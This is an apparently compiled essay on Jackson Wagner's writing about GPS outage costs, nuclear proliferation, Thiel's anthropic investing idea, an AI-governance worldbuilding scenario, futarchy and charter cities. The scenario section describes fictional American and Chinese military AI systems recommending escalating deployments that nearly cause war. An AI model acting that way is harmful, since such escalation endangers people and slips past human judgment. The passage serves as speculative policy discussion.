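# Jackson Wagner's career and writing on governance and forecasting

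## From satellite navigation to writing about effective altruism

Jackson Wagner is an aerospace engineer turned scriptwriter who writes about institutions, mostly ones that hardly anyone has tried, such as markets that forecast events, cities with their own legal codes, and new ways of voting and taxing. They worked on satellite navigation at Xona Space Systems from 2020 to 2023 and went on to write scripts for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel. Most of their essays appeared on the EA Forum, the main public discussion site of the effective altruism movement. They also post on LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI, and run a Substack newsletter, Nuka Zaria.

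Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members use the term "cause areas" for the problems they fund and work on, such as malaria or AI risk. Longtermists, one wing of the movement, care most about the far future, and therefore about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many rank AI high among these risks because of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

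In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law this year, and it trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 40 per cent expects to make 10 cents on each contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 per cent has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and an onlooker can read 30 cents as a 30 per cent chance.

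Wagner sees better institutions partly as a way to reduce the risk from AI. In a LessWrong comment on what to do if alignment looks hopeless, Wagner suggested controlling the world's supply of computing hardware to gain time for alignment research, enhancing human intelligence and improving governance through means such as prediction markets and voting systems. In an EA Forum comment about systemic change, Wagner wrote that they knew of no big organisation devoted to spreading prediction markets, and considered this one of the most promising opportunities for large reforms.

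### Engineering, a newsletter and scripts

In *How bad would it be if GPS satellites were shot down* (2026), Wagner gives the dates of the Xona job and mentions being an early employee. An older forum profile lists the post as Space Systems Engineer. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a constellation of about thirty large American satellites that carry atomic clocks and broadcast accurate timing signals, which receivers use to work out their location. Xona plans a private successor with more satellites, which would be much smaller and cheaper, orbit lower and broadcast stronger signals. Wagner noted in 2026 that this constellation did not exist yet.

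The writing started while Wagner was still an engineer. In June 2021 they cross-posted a long essay to the EA Forum from their new personal site. Wagner explains on their LessWrong profile that they write about effective altruism and longtermism on Nuka Zaria, and about puzzle video games and other things on the personal site. In 2022 Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley won second place in a worldbuilding contest with a scenario about governing AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* podcast later devoted its first episode to the scenario.

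That summer a friend urged Wagner to apply for a grant and become a full-time researcher and blogger. In *Grantees* (2022), Wagner called the idea "somewhat insane, albeit enticing" and asked people who already lived on grants how they did it. Wagner wanted to know whether anyone expected to renew a grant every year until retirement, whether any funder could commit for longer, and whether some organisation should offer "EA Tenure", a steady income for people pursuing their own projects. Wagner also asked whether a $50,000 grant was worth as much as a $50,000 salary after the grantee had covered taxes, healthcare and retirement savings.

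The American respondents largely agreed about pay but disagreed more about job security. Steven Byrnes, a grant-funded researcher, had found grant income considerably worse than the same sum in wages, because a self-employed person also pays the employer's share of payroll tax and buys their own insurance. A commenter named River replied that a $50,000 salary costs an employer perhaps $75,000 to $100,000, so the fair comparison is with a bigger grant. On security, Byrnes held that marketable skills are the only real protection, and that winning a grant one year is strong evidence of winning one the next. Linch, another commenter, thought this overstated for first grants, because a funder may reasonably back a newcomer with only a 20 per cent chance of being outstanding in order to find out whether they are. Linch did not know how often funders renew grants, but advised people on three-month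 or one-year grants not to consider them as secure as an ordinary job unless the funder had said they were. Linch seems right about beginners. Byrnes had done well on renewals himself, but he noted that this was a sample of one.

Wagner's job at Xona ended the next year. In July 2023 they posted a draft script for Rational Animations about charter cities, which are new cities with many of their own laws that remain part of their host country. Wagner uses the title "scriptwriter" on a later profile. They give only years for the Xona job, so it may have overlapped with the scriptwriting.

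Wagner has some sympathy for people who stake a career on a long shot, even though they look silly if it fails. Responding to a story about Christians who had rearranged their lives around an imminent Second Coming, Wagner listed similar gambles that succeeded, or might have: following Muhammad to Medina, leaving a professorship in the 1940s for a secret weapons project in New Mexico, and sticking with electronic cash in the mid-2000s, when most such projects had failed.

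The 2026 post on GPS grew out of research that Wagner did because of the job and an interest in effective altruism. Wagner asks what could take down the whole system and what that would cost. A great power at war could do it with missiles, satellites that manoeuvre alongside their targets and sabotage them, or jamming from orbit. Advanced AI might do it by hacking. A solar storm probably could not, because GPS satellites are built to withstand far more radiation than most satellites, and storms from stars like the Sun seem to reach at most about four times the strength of the Carrington event, the benchmark storm of 1859.

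Wagner drew on two official studies of the cost of an outage, whose estimates differ by a factor of about ten when scaled to the United States. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated that a 30-day outage would cost the American economy of 2017 around $1 billion a day, counting mainly business losses. A British study of a seven-day outage in 2021 estimated £1 billion a day, equivalent to $7.5 billion to $11 billion when scaled up to the United States. Its estimate was higher because it also counted hours lost in traffic and unanswered emergency calls. Wagner settled on $2 billion to $5 billion a day for a long outage in 2021, then doubled it for 2026, guessing that the economy's reliance on GPS had doubled. The resulting $4 billion to $10 billion a day is in the range of Wagner's estimate for covid's first year in the United States, about $5 billion a day.

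The doubling is the weakest step. The British study found that the benefits of GPS doubled between 2017 and 2021, but that the cost of an outage rose by only about 6 per cent because some sectors had become more resilient. Wagner doubts the 6 per cent figure. If it is right and the trend held, the cost in 2026 would be close to that in 2021, and losing GPS would cost about as much as covid only at the top of the range. Either way, Wagner does not call losing GPS an existential risk or a new cause area.

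One reader instead attacked the war scenario, arguing that armed forces have other means of navigation, so destroying the satellites would mostly hurt civilians, including those in every country outside the war. Wagner agreed that only an all-or-nothing war between great powers would make such an attack likely, but pointed out that many drones and guided bombs rely on GPS alone. The reader replied that Ukraine's front-line troops have coped with local jamming for years and have found other ways to fly their drones. This is a real problem for the claim that GPS would be a tempting early target. Wagner left the military side for a planned second part.

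Many of the other posts are short, and their subjects vary widely. Wagner has told the story of the Toba supervolcano as creative non-fiction, posted an estimate of the size of heaven under the title *Longtermism in 1888*, asked for gift cards that people could spend on effective charities, and proposed radio advertisements against cousin marriage in poorer countries. In the post with the most comments (43), Wagner asked whether effective altruists could make use of a burst of news about Elon Musk and world hunger.

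### A world where any country could build the bomb

Wagner's two long essays of 2021 are both about catastrophe, and both start from somebody else's thought experiment. *Nuclear Strategy in a Semi-Vulnerable World*, from June, starts from one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if, roughly, some level of technological development almost certainly brings devastation. In his thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The secret would eventually get out, and any angry person could then destroy a city. The only defences left would be extreme ones, such as a worldwide police state that watches everybody.

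Wagner wanted a case between this and real history. Natural uranium is about 99 per cent uranium-238, but a real bomb needs material enriched to more than 80 per cent uranium-235, as well as explosives shaped and timed with great precision. So Wagner supposes that natural uranium in a box of TNT would make a bomb, and that the whole world learns this in 1950. This removes the two main obstacles to building a bomb, but uranium is still much rarer than glass. Governments could seize the mines and ban nuclear power. But North America, the Soviet Union, China, India and several parts of Africa all have large deposits, so a determined country could still get some uranium, though most lone individuals could not.

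A country with a bomb would also need a way to deliver it. In 1950 nobody had intercontinental missiles and few countries had long-range bombers, so a poor country might own a few warheads but have no better way to deliver one than hiding it on a ship. Wagner expects the great powers to guard missile technology closely for this reason, and expects the imbalance to make the world less stable. Nuclear strategists generally hold that the superpowers became less tempted to strike first once each could hit back after an attack, chiefly from submarines. Poor or landlocked countries would have no such fleet. Anonymous attacks would also become attractive because there would be so many suspects, and rich countries would close their ports to all but a few trusted partners. Wagner notes that closing the ports would have done less economic damage than it sounds, because trade was only about 8 per cent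 of world output in 1950.

Wagner guesses that wars between states would become much rarer and that some of those that still happened would be nuclear, but is less hopeful about civil wars and can imagine half of them involving a stray warhead. Wagner claims no special knowledge of nuclear strategy, and the essay doesn't test these guesses.

The more original part is about how governments would respond. Wagner describes a scale of global coordination, from a single totalitarian world government, to a close alliance of all the major governments, to rival empires that each police their own territory, then superpowers fighting through proxies, regional stand-offs, and finally general fragmentation. A halfway point between today's world and world government, Wagner points out, could mean fewer, larger blocs that might hate each other, just as easily as the stronger United Nations people tend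 to imagine. In the 1950 scenario, Wagner thinks rival empires are the most likely outcome, and perhaps the best one available. Britain and France would keep their colonies, the United States would police Latin America, and the Soviet Union and China would police their own spheres. If Moscow and Beijing instead armed communist rebels, the West would have to choose between a first strike that killed millions and a retreat behind its own borders.

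How much repression would be worth accepting depends on whether a local nuclear war tends to draw in the superpowers. If it does, even small wars threaten everyone, and strict global policing is worth the repression. If outsiders can easily stay out, the leading countries could let small wars happen and guard their own borders. Wagner does not know which is true. The question also matters outside the thought experiment, because Wagner thinks the real world is going through the same proliferation, only more slowly, with time to develop defences and negotiate treaties. If the world is heading towards bigger blocs, Wagner would rather see small countries form voluntary ones, like the European Union or NATO, than fall under a distant superpower.

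At the end, Wagner reverses the advice for AI. They argue that even an incompetent empire can suppress uranium mining, but suppressing AI would only gain time because someone must eventually solve alignment, and they doubt that any existing government could. When a problem is beyond a civilisation's present abilities, Wagner argues, it is better to decentralise, experiment with governance (for example, through charter cities) and accept a wider spread of outcomes in the hope that some turn out well.

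This argument depends on assuming that failure is almost certain, so that more variety can hardly hurt. If existing institutions have a decent chance of success, more variety could cause a catastrophe that would otherwise have been avoided. And one reckless country might be enough to ruin things for the careful ones if AI is as dangerous as Wagner believes. Wagner sees at least part of this problem, and ends the essay by asking how to encourage experiments in government while still cooperating to avoid arms races and ban dangerous research. They don't answer the question, and the essay received no comments on the EA Forum.

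### Why markets might ignore the end of the world

In October 2021 Wagner posted *X-Risk, Anthropics, & Peter Thiel's Investment Thesis* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It starts with the question of how effective altruists should invest money they plan to give away later, as they often have reasons to invest differently from other people. A second million means much less to a private person than the first, but it buys a charity nearly as many bednets, so a donor can take more risk. Some also favour mission hedging, which means buying assets that rise in value when the problem they care about gets worse, so that they have more to give when it is most needed. Without trying to settle these debates, Wagner added an idea from *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, a 2008 essay by the investor Peter Thiel.

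Thiel asked why stock markets seem so calm if civilisation is in real danger. Part of the answer is that pessimists lose their money during long booms and have little left to invest. The rest is anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that observers can only find themselves in worlds where observers exist. Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, so an investor has reason to plan only for worlds that still have markets and investors.

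Thiel's example is a share that will be worth $100 if civilisation succeeds, which has a one in ten chance, and effectively nothing otherwise. Its expected value is $10. But investors who survive to sell it will always get $100, so buyers might pay up to $100 for it. In general, if the good outcome has probability *p* and the share is then worth *V*, the expected value is *pV* but the price can rise to *V*, which is 1/*p* times the expected value. With a 2 per cent risk of collapse, this factor is about 1.02, too small to distinguish from ordinary stock market noise. With a 10 per cent risk, it is 1.11. Wagner had a similar doubt, and suspected that Thiel's idea offers an edge only to people who put the risk of catastrophe in their lifetime above roughly 10 per cent.

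This reasoning overlooks, though, that an investor who expects ruin can also spend the money now. The more likely the ruin, the stronger the case for spending, and if enough people did it, share prices would fall. Thiel's $100 holds only if investors feel they have no alternative to buying.

On this account, investors would ignore any outcome that wipes out today's investments, including extinction, a worldwide dictatorship, a communist revolution or even a sudden takeover by a benevolent AI. Longtermists care far more about extinction than about a financial collapse from which people recover, so the outcomes that Thiel thinks investors ignore do not match the ones that worry longtermists. Thiel also retells the history of bubbles, from the Mississippi Company of 1720 to Japan in the 1980s, as a series of premature bets on a peacefully unified world economy. Wagner found the word "globalisation"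 slippery, since Thiel used it for almost anything that ties the fates of distant peoples together. Wagner also could not see how less globalisation would do much about pandemics, AI or nuclear war.

Thiel recommends making the anthropic assumption deliberately. If the dangers are large, a future that avoids them must be strange, because a great deal had to go right, and he suggests investing in whatever that was. Most people instead ignore catastrophe by assuming it is very unlikely, so they picture a future much like the present. In Wagner's illustration, two investors agree that a vaccine technology would be invaluable in a terrible pandemic. One thinks such pandemics are very unlikely and doesn't invest. The other expects them, disregards the cases where civilisation collapses, and sees that the technology will be worth a lot in many of the remaining cases.

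Wagner thought altruists would have to invest differently from Thiel, who admired the business of insuring against global catastrophe because an insurer that survives has probably kept much of the premium. That approach suits someone who wants to be rich. But a donor who gets rich only if everything goes smoothly has no great danger left to spend the money on, and one who bets on total collapse won't get the chance to spend it. Wagner tentatively suggested betting on near misses and warning shots, disasters on the scale of covid, after which money for prevention would matter most. They made an exception for ALLFED, a group that plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, because it might profit on the eve of a war and use the proceeds for a last-minute expansion. Wagner had said that a full theory of altruistic investing was beyond them. The only reader to comment raised no objections,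 but thought such a theory was beyond any one person and wanted top finance and economics researchers to work on it.

The essay also suggests a way to measure existential risk. If market prices leave out the doomed worlds and careful forecasts include them, the gap between the two might show how large the danger is. Wagner's example is AI, which experts might think can be built while investors price AI companies as if it probably cannot. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI can be built and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that it is aligned. Out of 100 possible worlds, 9 have aligned AI, 81 have misaligned AI and 10 have none. An investor who disregards the 81 is left with 9 worlds with AI and 10 without, and so gives AI companies slightly less than even odds. The low price would then reflect fear about alignment, even though it looks like reassuring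 doubt about whether AI can be built.

Share prices are too crude for this because they move for many other reasons, and in 2021 the nearest thing to a market on AI was the stock of a company such as Google. Wagner hoped that prediction markets such as Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt would eventually allow more specific questions. The method also needs forecasts free of the distortion, which are hard to find. Metaculus, a forecasting site, rewards accuracy with points, but someone who correctly predicts a nuclear war is unlikely to receive any because the site would probably not survive the war. As Wagner notes, such a site can only ask its users to predict in good faith.

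## A prize-winning scenario for governing AI by 2045

Wagner's essay on nuclear strategy ended by asking how countries could experiment with new kinds of government while still cooperating to avoid arms races. The next year, Wagner sketched an answer in fiction for a contest about the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, organised the contest. It considered most portrayals of the future dystopian and offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful ones.

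The Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding competition asked entrants to describe a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, had existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in an uneasy balance of power, and the world had to have avoided major war and global catastrophe. Entrants used a timeline starting in 2022, two short stories about a day in 2045, answers to set questions and an original piece of art, music or video to explain how the world got there. The route had to be plausible but did not have to be the most probable one. The institute chose 20 finalists from 144 teams.

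"Peace Through Prophecy", which Wagner wrote with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, won a second prize in FLI's Worldbuilding Contest. Wagner recommended it, along with three rival entries, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. Another second prize went to "Meraki", by a team from CSER and another Cambridge research centre (CSER, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, 2022). In "Meraki", a network of AI systems controlled from a supercomputer under Antarctica administers much of the world. Wagner's team put more hope in new human institutions, with AI as an aid.

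### From local government to the Delhi Accords

In the story, the Chinese government starts encouraging local authorities to automate their paperwork with AI in 2024. Most provinces introduce modest systems similar to Estonia's online public services. Some go further and let economic models adjust certain tax rates, or combine AI with prediction markets. The results are better than expected. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, writes that the reforms spread because even weak AI makes forecasting and administration cheaper, and because rival cities and countries copy whatever seems to produce growth. Each reform also makes the next one easier, since a government that has adopted prediction markets might learn from them that it should change its voting system.

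Rivalry also pushes armies to adopt AI. In the 2030s governments rush to nationalise the leading labs but pay too little attention to alignment. In 2038, American and Chinese military AI systems around the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments, and each side's moves provoke the other's. For about a day both countries believe they are being invaded, until high-level talks end the crisis. People call it the Flash Crash War, after the 2010 stock market crash in which automated trading systems triggered one another.

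This crisis makes the dangers of AI every government's first concern, although Wagner notes that misalignment did not, strictly speaking, cause it. In 2040 the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords, under which they merge the top labs into a single Alignment Project, nationalise chip factories and supercomputer clusters, and ban dangerous research. People can still build on approved AI systems over the internet, but they cannot access the hardware or code. Several teams within the project try different approaches to alignment and look for flaws in each other's work. By 2045 a few slightly superhuman systems are doing medical and safety research under strict limits.

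Wagner argues that the superpowers would sign because nobody could tell who would win from such a transformation, or whether "winning" would mean anything. He compares their position to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. Wagner and Oatley discussed this idea in a 2023 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute. The argument works less well if one country is confident that it is ahead.

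The story is least convincing in 2038. After fourteen years of reform, governments are still deploying AI systems without considering the wider consequences, and only a near-war changes their minds. Better institutions help them respond firmly and with clear direction, which Wagner contrasts with the confused response to covid. But the happy ending still depends on a warning that terrifies everyone, stops short of war and comes a few years before superhuman AI. The accords also limit the pace of economic growth to calm competition between countries. Competition for growth had spread the reforms, so after 2040 something else would have to keep governments improving.

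### Laws that pass on a forecast

The story's most radical reform is in the United States. Voters still elect representatives, but Congress debates the contents of a weighted index, which includes life expectancy, social trust and GDP, instead of passing laws or budgets directly. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise or lower the index, and laws with a positive forecast pass automatically if they meet basic conditions, such as respecting rights and being easy to understand. This is a form of futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that voters choose the goals and prediction markets choose the policies expected to meet them.

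Each proposal needs two markets. *W* is the value of the index at some later date. The rule is to adopt the law if *E*[*W* | law], the expected value of *W* if the law passes, is higher than *E*[*W* | no law], the expected value if it does not.

In an example with invented numbers, the index stands at 100, and a contract pays a dollar for every point on the index in ten years. Congress is considering a law to speed up building permits. Contracts that count only if the law passes trade at $104, and contracts that count only if it fails trade at $101, so the law passes. The second market closes, and everyone who traded in it gets a refund. Someone who paid $102 in the first market keeps the contract and makes $4 if the index reaches 106. If the prices were reversed, the law would fail and the first market would close instead. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025)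 explains that an outcome that depends on a policy can never occur once the policy has been rejected.

The refunds let people bet on what a law would do without also betting on whether it will pass, but they also mean that nobody ever learns whether the $101 figure was right.

Lizka Vaintrob's *Issues with Futarchy* (2021), written during an internship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collects objections to the idea. One is that an index based on simple measures such as GDP will miss much of what people value and reward absurd policies. Vaintrob's caricature is a law that makes everyone spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills, on the assumption that each transfer would add to GDP. Subtler measures, such as surveys of happiness, are easier to corrupt, for instance by bribing pollsters. Hanson, in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, prefers a single standard measure for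 most big decisions, which would make any flaw in it more harmful. In the same piece, he replies to another critic's ten objections and argues that five of them would apply to any system that tried to solve the same problem.

Another worry is that richer traders can bet more, so their beliefs affect the price more, even on policies that poor people understand better. A rich trader might also try to get a law passed by manipulating the price. In Vaintrob's simplified example, a market with a $100,000 subsidy attracts about $1 million from well-informed traders who want a 10 per cent return. A manipulator would need about $1 million to overcome them, and more once others arrived to profit from the wrong price. Vaintrob thought this was a real risk but probably not a frequent one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, even a fully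 informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by causing the worse option to win.

The most important objection to Wagner's scenario is that prediction markets handle long-term questions poorly. Traders have good reason to correct a 10 per cent error in a market that pays out in a year, but little reason if it pays out in twenty. Bets never pay out if the world ends, so Vaintrob expects futarchy to seriously undervalue existential risks. In Wagner's story, prediction markets help the world see that it must solve alignment, but by the reasoning of his own essay on Peter Thiel, the fictional Congress's markets would be bad at pricing the danger of failing to do so. Vaintrob suggests adding an estimate of the chance of global catastrophe to the index, but thinks this would be hard to implement and get right.

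Vaintrob also doubts that decision markets suit international relations, which is a difficulty for the story because it ends in a treaty. She concluded that effective altruists should not spend resources promoting futarchy, partly because a badly implemented version could become rule by the rich. In 2023 a reader quoted this conclusion under Wagner's post. Vaintrob was much more supportive of modest uses, such as decision markets that inform voters.

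### Correlation or effect

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that even with honest, well-informed traders and a sound index, the markets would not estimate what a law would cause, which is what a government wants to know. They would estimate what the world will be like if the law passes, and its passage may be a sign of something else.

Dynomight's example is Tesla's board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might believe that a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have also heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, and the company may face worse trouble. So the share price conditional on firing could be low even though firing him would help. The market estimates P(A | B), the chance of A when we observe B, but the board needs P(A | do(B)), the chance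 of A if it makes B happen.

Letting the market decide removes the chair's motives, but Dynomight thinks the problem remains. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. Contracts pay $1 for heads, but the organiser tosses only the coin with the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. A is the better coin to toss, but people will pay more for B if traders are likely to discover which kind of coin it is. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser tosses it and the holder wins $1. If it always lands tails, its price falls and the holder gets a refund.

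Bolton Bailey tested this in a real market, revealing the truth about B a day before the close, and traders did bid B far above A. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepted the result but argued that the bias arises when prices form first, new information arrives next and the decision comes last. By the time Bailey's market closed, its prices were right. In Dynomight's second version, the market might close on any day, so B stays overpriced until the end. In response, Hanson proposed holding a market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as a third option. He also wants governments to announce when they will decide and to let insiders trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-makers know.

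In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggested randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that the market would otherwise accept. This should improve the estimates of what would happen without a law, but he admitted that the estimates for laws that pass could still be biased.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that these repairs fail because traders can create the bias themselves. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which everybody knows is slightly wasteful. If traders believe that a market would approve the bull only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy. Contracts that depend on approval then trade higher, and the bull gets built. The same logic could lead a market to reject a useful bailout, because passing it would suggest that a crisis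 was coming. Deciding a few cases by coin toss hardly helps, because if 5 per cent of decisions are random, 95 per cent of the correlation remains.

The disagreement is about whether traders learn anything from the decision that they had not already learned from the prices. If the decision follows at once from prices everyone can see, they learn little from it, and Hanson is right. The bull example is a problem when traders have to commit money while still learning from each other, which is also when a market is most useful. So the bias is probably smaller than the example suggests, though Hanson's fixes would not remove all of it. The only evidence from ordinary business is weak. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if it tested them, and the lower-priced features traded too high. Traders may have assumed that Ford would test only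 promising features. But some features were never shown to customers, and Ford may have refunded those bets, which could also explain the prices.

For elections, where a market can't make the decision, Scott Alexander proposed a different fix in *Mantic Monday* (2026). In his example, the Democrats would always produce three percentage points more growth than the Republicans, but there is a 25 per cent chance of an oil strike, which would boost the economy and help the Republicans win. Ordinary conditional markets would show a Democratic advantage of only about 1.4 points. Alexander would add a second set of markets on what the first set will show the day before the election, when everyone will know whether oil has been found, and these would show the full three points. He concedes that the method misses any influence on voters that traders don't know about that day.

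Deciding who may propose a law is a further difficulty. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) examines organisations that judge proposals by their effect on the value of a digital token. It describes ways a proposer can raise the token's price conditional on approval without creating matching value, and concludes that such systems need human reviewers. The fictional Congress would also need human reviewers, at least to decide which laws respect rights.

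These arguments are strongest against letting laws pass automatically based on market forecasts. Even Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as decision-makers treat them as sceptically as any other correlation. Wagner's story could still work if officials used markets only for advice. Its Chinese provinces use forecasts and AI research assistants to evaluate policies, and nothing in the path to the Delhi Accords depends on markets making laws automatically. Reform would spread more slowly, since officials would still have to be persuaded.

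### A Plan B that takes decades

Wagner's own case for better governance starts with covid. They quote the writer Gwern, who called the pandemic "x-risk on easy mode": experts had warned of it for decades, it moved slowly enough to watch, and cheap countermeasures existed, yet most governments did badly. AI could be harder to handle in each of these respects.

Wagner observes that most plans on LessWrong try to get round incompetent governments. Researchers would build an aligned superintelligence first and then use it to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Wagner considers this a decent Plan A, since nearly every good outcome requires solving alignment anyway. But it might work less well if AI improves gradually and many groups have similar systems, because no single project would be far enough ahead to stop the rest. Plan B is global coordination, usually to give alignment researchers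 more time. One post Wagner cites compares it to Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear programme and suggests that activists might slow AGI research at the big technology companies.

The Delhi Accords are a version of Plan B, and their control of chip factories applies Wagner's LessWrong suggestion about computing hardware. The nuclear essay favoured decentralising instead. In the scenario, decentralised experiments come first and produce governments that can be trusted with central control.

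Wagner sees better governance as a complement to technical work, since people with different skills can pursue both at once. Wagner also thinks effective altruists put too much effort into reforming prestigious institutions from within, and wants more radical small-scale experiments outside them, including charter cities, which also appear in the scenario.

Wagner admits that all this is slow, and that it might be very helpful in 2070 but not by 2030. They describe the task as telling the "most realistic possible story under a set of unrealistic constraints", not as making a forecast. They doubt that humanity will be lucky enough to stumble into better government, and their story follows a route that people might barely manage with great effort. Even the capable civilisation in the story might fail to align a superintelligence on a short schedule. Wagner warns readers not to take any of the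 contest entries as a sign that alignment "will work itself out in the end".

In the story, concern about powerful AI grows in the 2030s, and the accords of 2040 put the leading labs, the chip factories and the supercomputers under government control. Their nearest real counterpart in America, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came sooner, in September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary.

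## The Rational Animations script on charter cities

Rational Animations makes animated films for YouTube about effective altruism, AI alignment and the far future. In July 2023, Wagner posted the charter cities draft on the EA Forum and asked readers to check it before the animators began. As far as Wagner knew, the channel had not published a draft there before.

The video came out in February 2024. The forum post with the final text, by Wagner and a pseudonymous second author called Writer, credits Wagner with the script and Writer with feedback. Wagner did not write the channel's companion video about GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. In the comments on the forum post, Wagner mentioned that the channel was also drafting a video on the risk of stable totalitarianism.

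Wagner had a practical reason for the choice of subject. Many of the channel's upcoming videos were about technical problems in AI alignment, and it needed some variety to keep attracting new viewers.

### Why build a whole city?

The script begins with economic growth. Wagner grants that aid saves lives but says today's rich countries did not get rich through it. In Singapore, output per person rose from $428 in 1960 to about $83,000, while life expectancy rose from 65 to 85 and literacy from 57 to 97 per cent. Wagner did not adjust the dollar figures for inflation. American prices rose about tenfold over that period, so the real increase in output per person was closer to twentyfold.

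Few countries have managed anything similar, and Wagner names institutions as one important reason. Investors and residents need courts that settle cases fairly, governments that can build roads and power lines, and assurance that nobody will seize their savings. Reforming old institutions is hard because somebody always benefits from the way they work now. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize, suggested avoiding this problem by starting a new city. It would keep the host country's constitution, criminal code and treaties, but set its own rules on tax, immigration, business and civil courts.

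Wagner's main example is Itana, a town for technology workers near Lagos, led by the Nigerian entrepreneur Iyinolowa Aboyeji. Nigeria's government insists on cheap electricity, which wins votes. Power companies therefore lose money on what they transmit, and the grid works for less than eight hours a day. If Itana could write its own business rules, it could pay more for a steady supply. It also hopes to issue visas quickly and make companies easy to register.

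Wagner argues that building a whole new city to test a few regulations is not excessive, because poor countries are building cities anyway. Lagos has grown from eight million people to sixteen million in twenty years, and the United Nations expects 2.5 billion more city-dwellers worldwide by 2050.

Wagner's larger hope is that charter cities will help people who never move to one. They could inspire other governments, as Hong Kong did when Chinese provinces copied its economic policies. The growth that followed lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Charter cities could also increase governance competition, the pressure on governments to improve because people and firms can leave for better-run places. Finally, they could try laws that no country has. Telosa, a planned city, would base its economy on a land tax, and others might use prediction markets to inform public decisions.

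Competition is the most distant of these benefits because it requires many charter cities and people who are free to move to them. A small town for technology workers, for example, puts little pressure on a government that mistreats its farmers.

### What the comments changed

The first commenter on the draft thought it read too much like an advertisement because it left out failed attempts at charter cities and a sceptical report by Rethink Priorities. Wagner answered that they wanted the tone of a hopeful magazine column, somewhere between persuasion and a forum post, but admitted that as "a huge fan of charter cities" they might have strayed towards propaganda. Another commenter said more bluntly that the draft used Romer's Nobel prize to lend weight to the idea, and that viewers would feel deceived if they later learned he had given up on the idea.

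Wagner had cut a passage on political obstacles from an earlier version to save space. After these comments they wrote a new one, which went into the video almost unchanged. It warns that a host country must give up a lot of its authority, and says that Romer worked on projects in Madagascar and Honduras and abandoned both.

In the new passage, Wagner mistakenly writes that the Madagascar project collapsed when voters removed the president's party. In fact, a coup deposed President Marc Ravalomanana in 2009, less than two months after Romer had won his approval for two charter cities. An election loss is an ordinary risk that a developer can plan for, whereas a coup suggests that the country was never stable enough for a project lasting decades.

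In Honduras, Romer agreed to join a commission that would oversee the new zones, but the government signed a deal with investors without the commission's consent. The Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2012. Congress then dismissed the four justices who had voted against them, and Romer distanced himself from the project. The script mentions his complaint that Honduran business interests had corrupted the plan, but not the justices' dismissal.

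Wagner also changed his example of a city inspiring national reform. In the draft, the example was Itana, whose success might one day persuade Nigeria to reform, which would benefit 200 million people. He replaced it with Hong Kong's influence on China, which is better evidence because it actually happened.

The rest of the criticism had little effect on the video, which doesn't discuss how special economic zones have performed, what a city costs or what Rethink Priorities concluded. Special economic zones are areas where a country relaxes some taxes, tariffs or business rules to attract investment. The script mentions them only as a precedent that makes charter cities seem less strange. Wagner worried that many viewers had never heard of them, and the script was already long for a video of 10 to 15 minutes. The video still ends by recommending the Charter Cities Institute, the main group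 promoting charter cities. People associated with the institute had also commented on the script.

Another commenter argued that investors cannot protect themselves from a badly governed host country, which may seize the city. The commenter thought the only suitable hosts would be fairly poor autocracies with a long record of stability, such as Morocco, which was already doing well. Wagner called this "almost a fully general argument" against political reform. He replied that many countries lie between terrible and excellent government, and that a few successes would make it easier to persuade the next host. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that reform is hard, but a weaker answer to the worry about seizure, because a charter city needs successive governments to keep the same promise.

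### The numbers from Rethink Priorities

The first commenter cited Schukraft and Bernard's *Intervention report*, which Rethink Priorities published in June 2021. The report found no true charter city to measure, so it relied on special economic zones as the nearest equivalent. Its main evidence was a 2017 World Bank study that used night-time lights to estimate growth in 346 zones between 2007 and 2012. Only 65 zones outperformed their country. The median zone grew 0.95 times as fast as its country, and most features of a zone's rules or tax breaks had little bearing on how well it did.

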